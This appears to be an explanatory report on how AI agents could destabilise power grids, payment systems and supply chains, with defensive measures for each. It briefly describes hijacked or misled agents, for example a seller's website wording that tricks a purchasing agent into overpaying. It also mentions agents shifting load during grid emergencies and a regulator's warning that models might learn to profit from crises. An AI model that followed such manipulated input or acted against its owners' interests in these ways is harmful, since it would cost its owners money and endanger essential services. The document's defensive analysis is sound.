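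Grid operators can also prepare for such attacks when they set each generator's output. *Protecting the Grid against MAD Attacks* describes ways to choose outputs so that a sudden change in demand overloads no lines, or so that operators can clear any overloads quickly. Route Fifty (2019) reported that in tests on a small standard model, this protected against a 9% increase in demand and raised operating costs by about 6%. Operators would pay the extra cost every day, even if no attack occurred.

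All these results come from simulations, and nobody is known to have blacked out a grid using household appliances. But large loads have changed suddenly on real grids without any attacker.

### When data centres disconnect together

On 10 July 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a power line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, describes the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. The line's protection cut the power and then tried several times to restore it, as it should, in case the fault had cleared. The fault was permanent, so the local voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second.

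Many of the data centres had controls that counted voltage dips and typically moved the whole site to backup power after three dips within a minute. The site then stayed on backup power until a person switched it back. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and didn't return for hours. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand in total. The frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, and operators brought the voltage back to normal without much trouble.

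This did not require any equipment at the data centres to malfunction. Like the confirmation rule in San Francisco's robotaxis, the three-dip rule is prudent for any one site and causes trouble only when many sites follow it at once. Grid planners had always prepared for the sudden loss of large generators rather than large customers, which is partly why they hadn't expected it.

A much bigger loss followed on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 MW of demand moved to backup power within roughly a minute (Wharton, 2026, *Dominion Load Transfer Event*). This was the most ever recorded by PJM, which runs the grid in 13 US states and Washington, D.C., and more than a fifth of the demand in the area served by the utility Dominion. Dominion's preliminary timeline shows a loss of nearly 3,000 MW and another of about 1,100 MW a minute later. The first loss, a common-mode failure, raised the voltage and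 caused more sites to disconnect in a cascade. The original fault occurred when a cable pulled out of its fitting, probably because the bolts were badly tightened.

The frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, and the data centres reconnected within 30 minutes. The grid could absorb the loss of demand because it is part of a network covering most of eastern North America. On the smaller grid in the charger example, losing 3,800 MW of demand would make the frequency start rising at about 0.8 Hz a second.

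PJM thinks the data centres' settings are too cautious. It reported that Emanuel Bernabeu, chairing a committee meeting, said the line's protection had cleared the fault normally and the data centres should have stayed connected. The data centres' owners have a reason to disagree, because a voltage problem can interrupt their computers. Disconnecting mostly harms others, so voluntary changes may not be enough.

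### New rules for large computing loads

NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, on 4 May 2026. It was the third in NERC's history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reported that computing sites were dropping off the grid or causing large swings in power within seconds, leaving little or no time to respond.

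NERC's alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) sets out seven actions for grid companies. They should collect detailed data on how each computing site behaves, study which faults could make many sites disconnect, and work with owners to keep sites connected through brief faults. New sites should, if possible, be tested at 10% above and 10% below normal voltage. Grid companies should also repeat their studies when a site's use changes, for example from mining cryptocurrency to training AI. The companies had to report their progress by 3 August but face no penalty for ignoring the recommendations.

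Binding reliability standards for large computing loads are moving toward adoption. *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (Patel, 2026) reported in October that the drafts were going to NERC's board. The versions listed for public comment cover connection studies and modelling, operating data and communications, and the coordination of protective equipment (NERC, 2026). The standards would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). In November, NERC and PJM each sent proposals to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which has to approve them.

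NERC's first set of standards leaves out the most important requirement, a minimum ability for large sites to stay connected when voltage or frequency briefly goes out of range. Wharton expected that requirement to follow in 2027. Rather than wait, PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve its own version from 16 January 2027, with a year for existing sites to comply, and said it would have reduced the effects of the July event. PJM still has to write rules on how quickly large sites may change their demand. It serves about 10 GW of these loads now and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030.

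A hundred 40 MW data centres with the same backup software could drop 4,000 MW together, but the rules wouldn't apply to any of them because each is below the 50 MW threshold. Grid companies could close this gap by also counting smaller sites that share an owner or a type of control system.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Digital Substation reports losses of 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, in a cascade that took about 90 seconds. The blackout is Europe's best recent evidence of how a modern grid collapses and restarts, although AI agents had no part in it.

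The 2025 Iberian blackout had many interacting causes, including swings in power and voltage, gaps in voltage control, and the disconnection of generators in Spain, according to an expert panel's final report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators. As the voltage rose, generators disconnected to avoid damage. Some had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected. Relays then began cutting off customers automatically, but this couldn't stop the collapse. Cutting off customers helps when there is too little supply, but it also tends to raise the voltage, which was already too high.

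Spain and Portugal restarted their grids in two ways at once. Power came in through the links with France and Morocco, the first within about 15 minutes. Hydroelectric and other power stations that could start without outside power each supplied a small area, which crews then enlarged. Some early attempts failed, and certain lines kept disconnecting. According to Power Peak Digest, Spain had eight such areas running by 3:30 p.m., about three hours after the collapse. Portugal's transmission system was fully working again at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's at 4 a.m., more than 15 hours after a cascade that had lasted a minute and a half.

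### Local limits on devices

A charger can measure the grid's frequency at its own socket, without an internet connection. Its controller could prevent charging from starting when the frequency was below 49.8 Hz, for example, and reduce the charging power as the frequency fell further, whatever an agent told it to do. This would work even if an attacker took over the agent, provided the attacker couldn't also rewrite the controller's program.

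If every device uses the same threshold, however, the protection can cause a sudden change. Germany once required many solar panels to switch off when the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. That was reasonable when panels were rare, but by 2011 several gigawatts could have switched off at once, while the reserves of the whole continental grid covered a sudden loss of 3 GW. Germany then had to arrange changes to about 300,000 systems. Having devices reduce their power gradually, or giving them different thresholds, is safer.

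A ramp limit caps how quickly demand can rise or fall. An energy supplier could apply one with a token bucket that counts megawatts instead of payments. If all suppliers' agents together could add no more than 300 MW a minute, a million chargers would take 23 minutes to start. The limit should also apply when chargers stop, because a million stopping together would make the frequency rise as quickly as a million starting together would make it fall. It should not restrict reductions in charging when the frequency is already falling and a rapid drop in demand would help.

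Ramp limits also help after a failure. NERC's review of the Virginia event recommends that agreements with large customers specify how fast those customers may reconnect. At 200 MW a minute, the 3,800 MW that disconnected in July 2026 would take 19 minutes to reconnect.

### Disconnecting customers in stages

If reserves can't stop the frequency from falling, relays disconnect groups of customers at a series of thresholds. England and Wales have nine stages between 48.8 and 47.8 Hz, which together can remove 60% of demand. Each relay acts on the frequency it measures, so nobody has to send a command. Grid companies choose the groups in advance and apply their minimum service levels by trying to disconnect hospitals and other essential users last.

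In the charger example, suppose demand was 30 GW before the chargers raised it to 37 GW. The first three stages would remove 20% of the total, or 7.4 GW, enough to restore the balance if no generators had disconnected. A fifth of customers would lose power so that cars could charge at a cheap rate. It would be far better for the chargers to switch off first, at a frequency above 48.8 Hz.

Britain used the first stage of its automatic load shedding on 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike and the loss of several generators. Relays cut off about a million customers, as planned, and all of them had power again within an hour. But the low frequency also shut down dozens of trains of one design that ran the same software. Many couldn't move until a technician arrived, so the rail disruption lasted much longer than the power cut.

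AI agents could interfere with staged disconnection by trying to be helpful. If a data centre loses power, an agent might move its computing to another site in the same country, adding demand just when relays are cutting it. During a frequency emergency, agents that manage computing should therefore be unable to start new work anywhere on the affected grid.

### Islands and restarting without outside power

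An island is part of a grid that runs by itself after separating from the rest. It needs its own generation, a way to control frequency and voltage, and enough customers willing or forced to use less power. A planned island around a hospital and a waterworks might keep both running while the surrounding region has no power.

An island, a section of the grid cut off from the rest, is much easier to upset than a national grid. If an island stores 2 gigawatt-seconds of kinetic energy, a sudden 50 MW increase in demand makes the frequency start falling at about 0.6 Hz a second. About 7,000 car chargers switching on together would be enough to cause this. A limit on agents that suits the national grid is far too loose for an island. The simplest solution is for devices to ignore outside commands until the island reconnects.

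When everything has gone dark, engineers need a black start, which means restarting power stations without electricity from the grid. A typical sequence has five steps:

1. Batteries or a diesel generator start a power station, often a hydroelectric one.
2. The station energises a short stretch of line.
3. Operators connect customers in small blocks, so that the frequency stays within limits.
4. The new island supplies power to start larger stations.
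5. Operators match its frequency and voltage with those of a neighbouring island, then join the two.

The third step is delicate because appliances that have been off for hours tend to start together, so a district may draw much more power than usual. Car chargers should stay off until the grid operator gives permission or a long random delay has passed. Hijacked devices would be especially dangerous at this stage. Soltan and colleagues warned, in a passage quoted by SecureWorld, that an attacker could repeat a demand attack to disrupt the black start and prolong the blackout.

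A black start also shouldn't depend on the systems it is meant to restore. If the restart plan is stored in an AI assistant that runs in a distant data centre, staff may lose access to it when the data centre's backup fuel runs out or the connection fails. Operators need the plan on paper and crews who can work switches by hand, as crews in Ukraine did in 2015.

### Where AI advises and where it controls

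In late 2026, grid companies still use AI mostly for advice. Relays and the systems that adjust generators within seconds mostly work without it.

| Task | What usually acts on the result | Type of use |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand, wind and sunshine | Control-room staff and scheduling software | Advice |
| Ranking maintenance jobs | Engineers | Advice |
| Recommending how to relieve an overloaded line | Control-room staff | Advice |
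| Choosing when batteries and cars charge | Commands sent directly to the devices | Control |
| Moving or pausing computing work | The data centre's own software | Control of demand |

Outside the grid operator's control room, the equipment that software controls most directly belongs to customers. Octopus Energy, for example, offers British drivers a tariff under which its software decides when their cars charge. Such systems may use AI for forecasts without letting an agent make decisions, but their effect on the grid's frequency depends only on how much power they switch and how quickly.

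Bad advice can still cause a shortage. If an agent's demand forecast is 5 GW too low and scheduling software accepts it automatically, too few power stations will be ready the next evening. Control-room staff would have hours to notice the error and call on other stations, whereas a mistaken command to a million chargers would leave them less than a second.

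## Payments and bank deposits

Unlike a power grid, a payment system can usually run a few hours late without damaging anything. But money often can't be recovered once it has moved, and switching off an agent that has paid a thief doesn't bring the money back, so it is best to stop a bad payment before it is sent.

### Where staff can still stop a payment

Suppose one of the water company's agents pays a $500 chlorine invoice by bank transfer. The payment goes through four stages.

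| Stage | What happens | Who can still stop the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The agent tells the bank whom to pay and how much | The company, or a limit on the agent |
| Authorisation | The bank checks the agent's authority, the balance and signs of fraud | The bank |
| Clearing | The payment system passes on the details and works out what each bank owes | Sometimes the company's bank, before a cut-off time |
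| Settlement | Money moves between the banks' accounts, often at the central bank | Nobody |

A payment is final when it becomes unconditional and irrevocable. After that, the payer can normally get the money back only if the recipient agrees or a court orders it. Finality lets a supplier ship goods at once and prevents the failure of one bank from undoing thousands of earlier payments.

Older systems leave time between these stages. A shop gets card approval in seconds, but the money usually settles a day or more later, and the customer can dispute the purchase for months. Batch systems, which carry many wages and bills, collect payments and settle them later that day or over the next few days. Instant systems remove the gap. European Union rules require instant euro payments to arrive within ten seconds at any hour, and the US Federal Reserve's FedNow service also settles in seconds.

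In the earlier example, agents paid $150 million in false invoices in the 150 minutes before staff stopped them. If the bank had been holding the payments for a batch that evening, the company could have cancelled all of them. On an instant payment system, every payment would already have been final, and the thieves could have moved the money through several more accounts. The company could have asked the banks to return the money, but they could have returned only what was still in the accounts.

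### Caps, name checks and delays

Since 2021, Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, has by default limited individuals' transfers at night to 1,000 reais (roughly $200), after criminals began kidnapping people and forcing them to send money. Customers can ask for a higher limit, but the increase takes at least 24 hours. That wait would also keep a hijacked agent from raising the limit and emptying the account right away. The cap reduces what a thief can take from one account in one night, but its effect on crime is less certain, because thieves can wait until morning or use more accounts.

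Caps on customers' transfers don't protect the institutions that hold their accounts. In mid-2025, thieves used an insider's login at C&M Software, which connects smaller institutions to Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, to take more than 500 million reais from one of those institutions in a few hours. The central bank later capped each transfer at 15,000 reais for institutions that connect through such suppliers, until they meet stricter security rules. Under that cap, stealing the same amount would take more than 33,000 transfers. Software can easily send that many, so the cap has to be combined with a limit on the total amount transferred.

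A payee check compares the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account and warns the payer if they differ. Britain's largest banks introduced it in 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to offer it since October 2025. SurePay, which sells the Dutch version, has reported a fall of about 80% in the kind of fraud the check targets. In Britain, however, losses from scams in which victims send the money themselves rose from about £420 million in 2020 to £580 million in 2021, and were still about £450 million in 2024. Many scammers persuade victims to ignore the warning or to pay an account whose name matches their story. The water company could set its payment software to refuse any payment where the names don't match, so an agent couldn't ignore the warning. This would catch a real supplier's invoice with a changed account number, but not an invoice from a fake supplier with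 an account in its own name.

Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a suspicious payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the payment order. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and must use the time to investigate. The effect of this power is hard to isolate because mandatory refunds for many scam victims began the same month. The power covers payments that an agent makes because a criminal tricked it, but probably not payments that waste the owner's money through the agent's own error, because nobody has been dishonest. To delay those payments, a bank would need its customer's agreement in advance.

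### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, hackers inside the network of Bangladesh's central bank sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 instructions to pay a total of $951 million from the central bank's account. The instructions came through SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages, and had valid credentials. The New York Fed carried out five, worth $101 million.

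| Instructions | Value | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $850 million | Held for review, partly because an address contained "Jupiter", also the name of a company under US sanctions |
| 1 | $20 million | Recovered in Sri Lanka after a bank on the route queried the misspelling "fandation" |
| 4 | $81 million | Paid into accounts in Manila; most of the money disappeared through casinos |

Luck stopped most of the transfers in the 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank. Some drew attention because they contained the word "Jupiter", the name of a street in Manila that happened to match the name of an unrelated sanctioned company. Another drew attention because the attackers misspelled "foundation", a mistake that an attacker using a language model today probably wouldn't make. A rule based on the account's normal use would have been more dependable, because a central bank rarely sends tens of millions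 of dollars to private individuals.

The thieves also chose their time well, striking on a Thursday night, at the start of the weekend in Bangladesh. They disabled the printer that would have shown staff the transfers. By the time staff understood what had happened, New York was closed for the weekend, and Monday was a holiday in Manila. Bangladesh Bank's request to stop the payments had reached the Manila bank by Tuesday morning, but a branch still released most of the money that day. The New York Fed later set up a 24-hour hotline. On an instant payment system, a stop request that took even an hour would have been too late.

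### How agents prove they may spend

The main payment companies are building schemes that record what a customer has allowed an agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed documents called mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent can buy something while its owner is away:

1. The agent drafts the limits on the purchase, and the owner approves them on a screen that no AI model controls.
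2. The resulting "open" mandates name the agent's key, so another agent can't use them.
3. The agent chooses the goods, and the seller signs the final basket and price.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that basket.
5. The seller checks the basket against the owner's limits. The company that holds the card details checks the payment and releases a credential for it.

Ordinary, predictable software has to make these checks, even if an AI model runs other parts of the seller's system. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the available limits, which include an amount per payment, a total budget, a list of payees, a range of dates and a number of uses. If the request is vague, the seller can require the owner to come back and confirm, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

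Visa tells developers that it issues a token, or stand-in card number, for a particular agent, and that the customer approves the agent's instructions with a passkey. Mastercard launched a virtual card for agents in September 2026. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reported that cardholders can cap spending, choose retailers or require approval for each purchase. Mastercard calls its record of the cardholder's instructions Verifiable Intent.

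OpenAI and Stripe, a payment processor, developed the Agentic Commerce Protocol. It gives the seller a token that only that seller can use, with a maximum amount and an expiry time. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that the agent sets the maximum to match the transaction total. The cap therefore stops a seller from overcharging but does not restrain the agent. OpenAI introduced its first checkout feature in autumn 2025 and soon moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Its new ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, relies on customers to check each purchase. Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (2026) reports that users review the items, total and card before every purchase and approve it with a check such as a fingerprint scan.

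| Scheme | Record of consent | Who sets the spending limit | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AP2 | Mandates signed by the owner, or by the agent within limits the owner signed | Owner | Version 0.2; now with the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Stored instruction, approved with a passkey | Owner | Deployment still under way in September |
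| Mastercard's agent card | Verifiable Intent | Owner | Launched in September |
| Stripe's shared payment tokens | Token for one seller | Agent | Private preview in mid-2026 |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Record of each approval | Owner approves every purchase | US Pro subscribers only, from 13 November |

These schemes may converge, because Google and Mastercard have both given their designs to the FIDO Alliance. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, presented the designs as a common foundation for trust. Customers seem less eager, according to a survey that Sataua cited and the payments company ACI Worldwide commissioned. Only 7% of the US and British fashion shoppers surveyed would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance.

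### Purchases within the limits but against the owner's interest

Suppose the owner lets an agent spend up to $200 on a pump from an approved seller. Wording on the seller's website misleads the agent into paying $199 for a pump worth $80. The purchase would pass every check under AP2. The signed mandate might help the seller in a dispute, because it proves that the owner authorised purchases of this kind.

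An earlier version of AP2 listed six kinds of dispute, including an agent that exceeds its budget and a wrong item that the owner approved. None of the six covers a bad purchase within the owner's limits, and AP2 leaves liability to each payment network. Mastercard told Sataua that agent purchases would carry the same protections as ordinary card purchases, but it didn't say who would pay if an agent bought something outside its instructions. Visa's stored instruction has the same limitation as AP2, because it can prove what the customer allowed but not that the agent chose well. ChatGPT Wallet lets the customer refuse each purchase. But if the customer approves the overpriced pump, card protections for defective goods won't help, and the best remedy may be the seller's returns policy.

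OpenAI expects customers to eventually let agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or dates. Many purchases would then skip the approval step, which is the wallet's main protection against an agent that chooses badly.

AP2's budget applies to one mandate, so a company also needs a limit for its whole fleet of agents. Whoever checks the mandates also has to keep a running total of spending, because AP2's rule against using one mandate for several purchases is partly an instruction that a faulty agent might ignore.

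A mistake in the limits themselves could affect every agent that uses the same program. AP2 defines the limit on a single payment in cents, but its example is 100.50, which looks like dollars. Its example of a total budget is 1000.00, and it states no unit beyond the currency. A program that confused cents with dollars would set a limit 100 times too high or too low. Developers should test that a payment one cent over the limit fails.

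These schemes mostly cover card payments, which can still be disputed afterwards. AP2's developers plan to add real-time bank transfers, including Pix. The same mandate would then authorise payments that are final in seconds, so lower limits for those transfers would be sensible.

### A run on deposits driven by agents

A bank run can start even if every payment is genuine. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, about a quarter of its deposits. They had asked to withdraw another $100 billion by the next morning, when regulators closed the bank. Many customers were technology companies with the same investors and advisers, so warnings about the bank reached them at about the same time.

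Suppose a million people have told their agents to move their savings if their bank looks unsafe. A false report appears, and each agent moves $20,000 within ten minutes. The comparison with the 2023 withdrawals assumes that they were spread over ten hours.

| | Silicon Valley Bank | A million agents |
|---|---|---|
| Total withdrawn | $42 billion | $20 billion |
| Time | 10 hours | 10 minutes |
| Average rate | $70 million a minute | $2 billion a minute |

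The agents would withdraw less than half as much, but almost 30 times as fast. A bank with $100 billion in deposits and $15 billion in cash would run out of cash after seven and a half minutes. International liquidity rules typically assume that a bank in trouble loses 3% to 10% of ordinary household deposits over 30 days, whereas this bank would lose 20% in minutes, before its managers could meet. It could try to borrow against its other assets, but Silicon Valley Bank had a whole afternoon and still couldn't get enough collateral to the right lender in time. Instant payments also work on a Sunday night, when many lending facilities are closed.

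The payment system might not slow the run. A million transfers in ten minutes is about 1,700 a second. Pix has handled around 300 million payments in a day, an average of about 3,500 a second.

Deposit insurance should make such a run less likely. US insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, whereas most of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured. But an agent may not take insurance into account, or its owner may want to avoid losing access to the money for even a few days. Agents could also move deposits out of a healthy bank because a rival offers slightly more interest.

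Some banks currently prevent this by keeping outside agents away from customers' money. Cohen (2026), in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*, reported that the brokerage Charles Schwab was blocking agents that log in for clients. Schwab was stopping dozens of attempts a week, according to InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження. Банки США блокують ШІ-агентам доступ до фінансових рахунків клієнтів* (2026). It plans to let outside models see balances through a controlled connection, but not move money. JPMorgan Chase also bars outside agents. These blocks make a run by agents on either company unlikely for now. However, an agent that uses a customer's own browser may be hard to recognise, and customers may eventually prefer banks that allow agents.

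### Warnings about herding

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the world's major economies, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of the same AI models and data could make firms' trading, lending and pricing more alike, and so amplify market stress. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised similar concerns in April 2025, and added that a model might learn that it can profit from crises and act in ways that make them more likely.

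Both warnings describe plausible mechanisms rather than measured effects, and both are mainly about financial firms. Customers' agents would be harder to supervise because no bank can inspect the agents its depositors might use. A regulator could at least ask the few companies that supply most consumer agents what would make those agents move money.

### Whether withdrawal limits calm a run or start one

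The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983 that a bank can remove the reason for a run by promising to stop payments once withdrawals exceed the normal level. Customers who don't need their money yet then know the bank won't have to sell its assets at a loss to pay the people ahead of them. In their model, the promise works only if the normal level is predictable and everyone believes the bank will stop there.

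Experience with money market funds, which many investors treat like bank accounts, was less encouraging. US rules let certain funds block withdrawals or charge fees if assets they could quickly turn into cash fell below 30% of the total. When markets panicked in March 2020, investors withdrew faster from funds that were closer to this threshold. Regulators removed the link between the threshold and these restrictions in 2023. An agent could monitor such a threshold constantly and withdraw just before the fund reached it.

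A government can stop a bank run already under way by imposing limits on every bank at once. In June 2015 Greece closed its banks for about three weeks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. The outflow of deposits stopped, but some restrictions lasted until 2019 and businesses struggled to pay foreign suppliers.

For agents, a permanent withdrawal limit looks better than an emergency one, because reaching it doesn't suggest to customers that the bank is in trouble. If each agent could move only $1,000 a day without its owner's confirmation, a million agents could withdraw $1 billion a day instead of $20 billion. Owners could still move the rest themselves. The agents might all send their owners alarming messages asking for confirmation, but the replies would be spread over hours rather than seconds.

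Banks could also delay each large transfer by an agent by a random time of up to 24 hours. The $20 billion would then leave at about $14 million a minute, much more slowly than deposits left Silicon Valley Bank during its run, and owners could cancel their transfers if the report proved false. Both measures would give a solvent bank time to borrow and to correct a rumour, though they would not save an insolvent one.

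### Keeping wages and food moving

If agents overwhelm a payment system or attackers take over part of it, the operator can give up services in a planned order.

| Step | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents' purchases and transfers | Payments by people; wages |
| 2 | Large transfers that can wait | Wages, benefits, and payments to suppliers of food and medicine |
| 3 | Card approval by the affected banks | Stand-in approval by card networks |
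| 4 | All online card approval | Offline cards for food, medicine and fuel |
| 5 | All electronic payments | Cash |

The first step depends on telling agents' payments apart from customers' own. Visa's agent-specific tokens should make this fairly easy for cards, and a bank could block those tokens while leaving the customer's plastic card working. The block would not stop an agent that enters the ordinary card number.

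The operator needs to decide beforehand which payments get priority, for example by listing registered payroll accounts, so that it doesn't have to rely on an agent's labels. Employers can also send wages a few days early through a batch system, which leaves time to find another route. Staff can process a small number of large payments by hand. When the Bank of England's settlement system failed for about nine hours on 20 October 2014, staff processed the most urgent payments manually. The system came back in the afternoon, stayed open late and settled all of that day's roughly 143,000 payments.

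In stand-in processing, a card network approves purchases for a bank whose computers are down, using limits the bank set earlier. The network may not know the customer's current balance, so the bank accepts some losses. If agents caused the failure, stand-in processing could let them keep spending without the bank's own fraud checks. The bank can avoid this by setting the stand-in limit for agents' tokens to zero.

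Offline approval goes further, because the card's chip and the shop's terminal approve the purchase themselves and the terminal sends the details later. If 5 million people each spent $50 a day this way for a week, banks would be owed $1.75 billion without having checked any balances. If 2% of that proved uncollectable, the loss would be $35 million, a modest price for letting people keep buying food. Offline approval also excludes most agents, because somebody has to put a card in a terminal.

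The Nordic countries use little cash, so they have worked more than most on keeping payments running during disruptions. Sweden's central bank and the payment industry set 1 July 2026 as the deadline for enabling offline card payments for food, medicine and fuel during disruptions of up to seven days. Norway's domestic card scheme, BankAxept, has a reserve mode that some essential shops can use for a similar period, and Denmark has arranged offline card payments in supermarkets and pharmacies. Finland instead has emergency accounts that the authorities can activate if a bank stops working.

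Offline card payments don't replace the whole payment system. Customers generally need a physical card and its PIN, which people who pay only by phone may not have with them. Terminals need electricity, and a faulty update could disable many at once. Offline card payments also don't cover wages or rent, and a shop that sells food this way for a week still has to pay its wholesaler. Cash covers some of these gaps, but people need to have it at home already, because cash machines also need power and a network. In October 2024, Norway strengthened customers' right to pay in cash in most staffed shops, which helps keep tills, change and cash deliveries in place for an emergency.

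## Freight, ports and supply chains

Freight moves more slowly than electricity or money, so staff often have days to notice an agent's mistake. But correcting it can take weeks, because a ship carrying the wrong goods has to finish its voyage, and suppliers may already have reacted to the wrong order.

### What agents already do

C.H. Robinson (2026), a US company that arranges 37 million shipments a year, reported in March that hundreds of its AI agents were carrying out tasks such as pricing, planning, booking and routing. They process an order in 90 seconds and arrange appointments at 42,000 locations, according to a second company announcement. ITLN's *C.H. Robinson deploys AI agents to accelerate global freight routing* (2026) reported in October that the agents had moved into ocean freight, air freight and customs work. An ocean quote that once took up to three days now takes two or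 three minutes.

Most of these figures come from the company itself. It found 7% more on-time pickups when AI handled orders and appointments, but the shipments that suit automation may also be the easier ones. The Indian company Delhivery launched six logistics agents in September. The 5% to 8% cut in freight spending in ITLN's *TransportOne by Delhivery launches six AI agents for logistics* (2026) is a forecast.

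Many container terminals require trucks to book a time slot. CargoSprint sells software that automatically books slots at several terminals based on a dispatcher's preferences. This may be ordinary scheduling software, but many copies could still compete for the same slots. Vehicles that get their routes from one system can also crowd onto the same detour.

Agents seem to have less freedom in ordering stock. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes most uses of language models in supply chains as narrow, with one model doing one job, such as forecasting demand. Supply chains run entirely by agents appear to exist only in simulations.

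### The bullwhip effect

In the bullwhip effect, small changes in customer demand grow into larger changes in orders further up a supply chain. *The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, traces the name to executives at Procter & Gamble. They noticed that parents bought nappies at a steady rate, while retailers' orders fluctuated and the orders reaching the company fluctuated even more.

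Suppose a shop orders once a week. It forecasts weekly demand as the average of the past *p* weeks. It then orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to *L* weeks of forecast demand. Here *L* is the delivery time plus the one week between orders. Each order replaces what the shop has just sold and adjusts for any change in the forecast:

**order = latest week's demand + L × change in forecast**

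Each week the latest figure enters the average and the oldest drops out, so the forecast changes by the difference between them divided by *p*. This gives:

**order = (1 + L/p) × latest week's demand − (L/p) × demand in the week that dropped out**

If demand varies independently from week to week, the variance of the orders is (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² times the variance of demand. Multiplying this out gives the bound that Chen and colleagues published in 2000 in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*:

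**variance of orders ÷ variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²**

It is a lower bound because most shops also keep safety stock, and adjusting that stock adds variation. With *L* = 4 and *p* = 8, the variance grows at least 2.5 times. For example, if demand is normally 100 and rises to 140 for one week, the shop orders 160. When that week drops out of the average, the shop orders only 80, although customers are buying the usual 100.

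The derivation assumes the shop can return unwanted stock for free, but Chen and colleagues report that this assumption made little difference in simulations. The growth is smaller if busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks.

Each company up the chain repeats the process. The table uses formulas from Simchi-Levi's *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, with *L* = 4 and *p* = 8 at every stage.

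| Orders placed by | Growth in variance if each company sees only the orders it receives | Growth if all use the shop's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Wholesaler | 6.3 | 5 |
| Distributor | 15.6 | 8.5 |
| Factory | 39 | 13 |

Agents could make the effect smaller or larger. Saving three days on each order would reduce the shop's figure from 2.5 to 2.3. But if an agent averaged only the past two weeks to be more responsive, the figure would rise to 13. Industries with long delivery times are more exposed. *Deepbullwhip* (2026) notes that chip factories can take 12 weeks or more to deliver, which would give a figure of 9.5 with an eight-week average.

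The effect disappears if the shop always restocks to the same fixed level, because each order then equals the latest demand. A fixed level is therefore a useful fallback when an ordering agent fails, as long as someone changes it when demand really shifts.

### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers often study the bullwhip effect with the Beer Game, a simulation from the 1960s in which four players run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they order from the next company up the chain, and they pay for both unsold stock and late orders. Only the shop sees what customers buy, and deliveries typically take two weeks.

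Long and colleagues replaced the players with language-model agents and ran the 25-week game 30 times with each model. Customers bought 4 units a week at first and then 8. Compared with teams drawn from more than 100 students, GPT-5 mini had 33% lower costs on average and Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, had 77% lower costs.

| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 |
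| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on the whole chain's costs | 952 | 1,353 |

Although the averages were good, identical runs produced very different results. Long and colleagues call this variation "agent bullwhip". Agents facing the same demand ordered different amounts each time, and the differences grew over the weeks and towards the factory, even when customers bought exactly 4 units every week. Asking the model 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't help, because the model tended to repeat the same errors, such as ignoring goods already on the way.

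A spending cap worked better, reducing average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. The paper gives the average reduction for Qwen as 3% in one place and 22% in another, but the cap cut the cost of Qwen's worst run by 45%. In the later tests, the cap was twice total customer demand, which a real company couldn't know in advance.

Training the agents to lower the whole chain's costs helped most, but training each one to lower only its own company's costs gave worse results than no training. This is worrying because real supply chains consist of separate companies, each with a reason to tune its agents for its own benefit.

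*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar game played by DeepSeek and GPT models, with each 20-period setup repeated 32 times. The variance of orders rose by 74% to 82% along the chain, although the agents knew the pattern of demand. A simple formula based on recent sales produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect. Companies might therefore do better to order routine goods by formula and use agents for exceptions.

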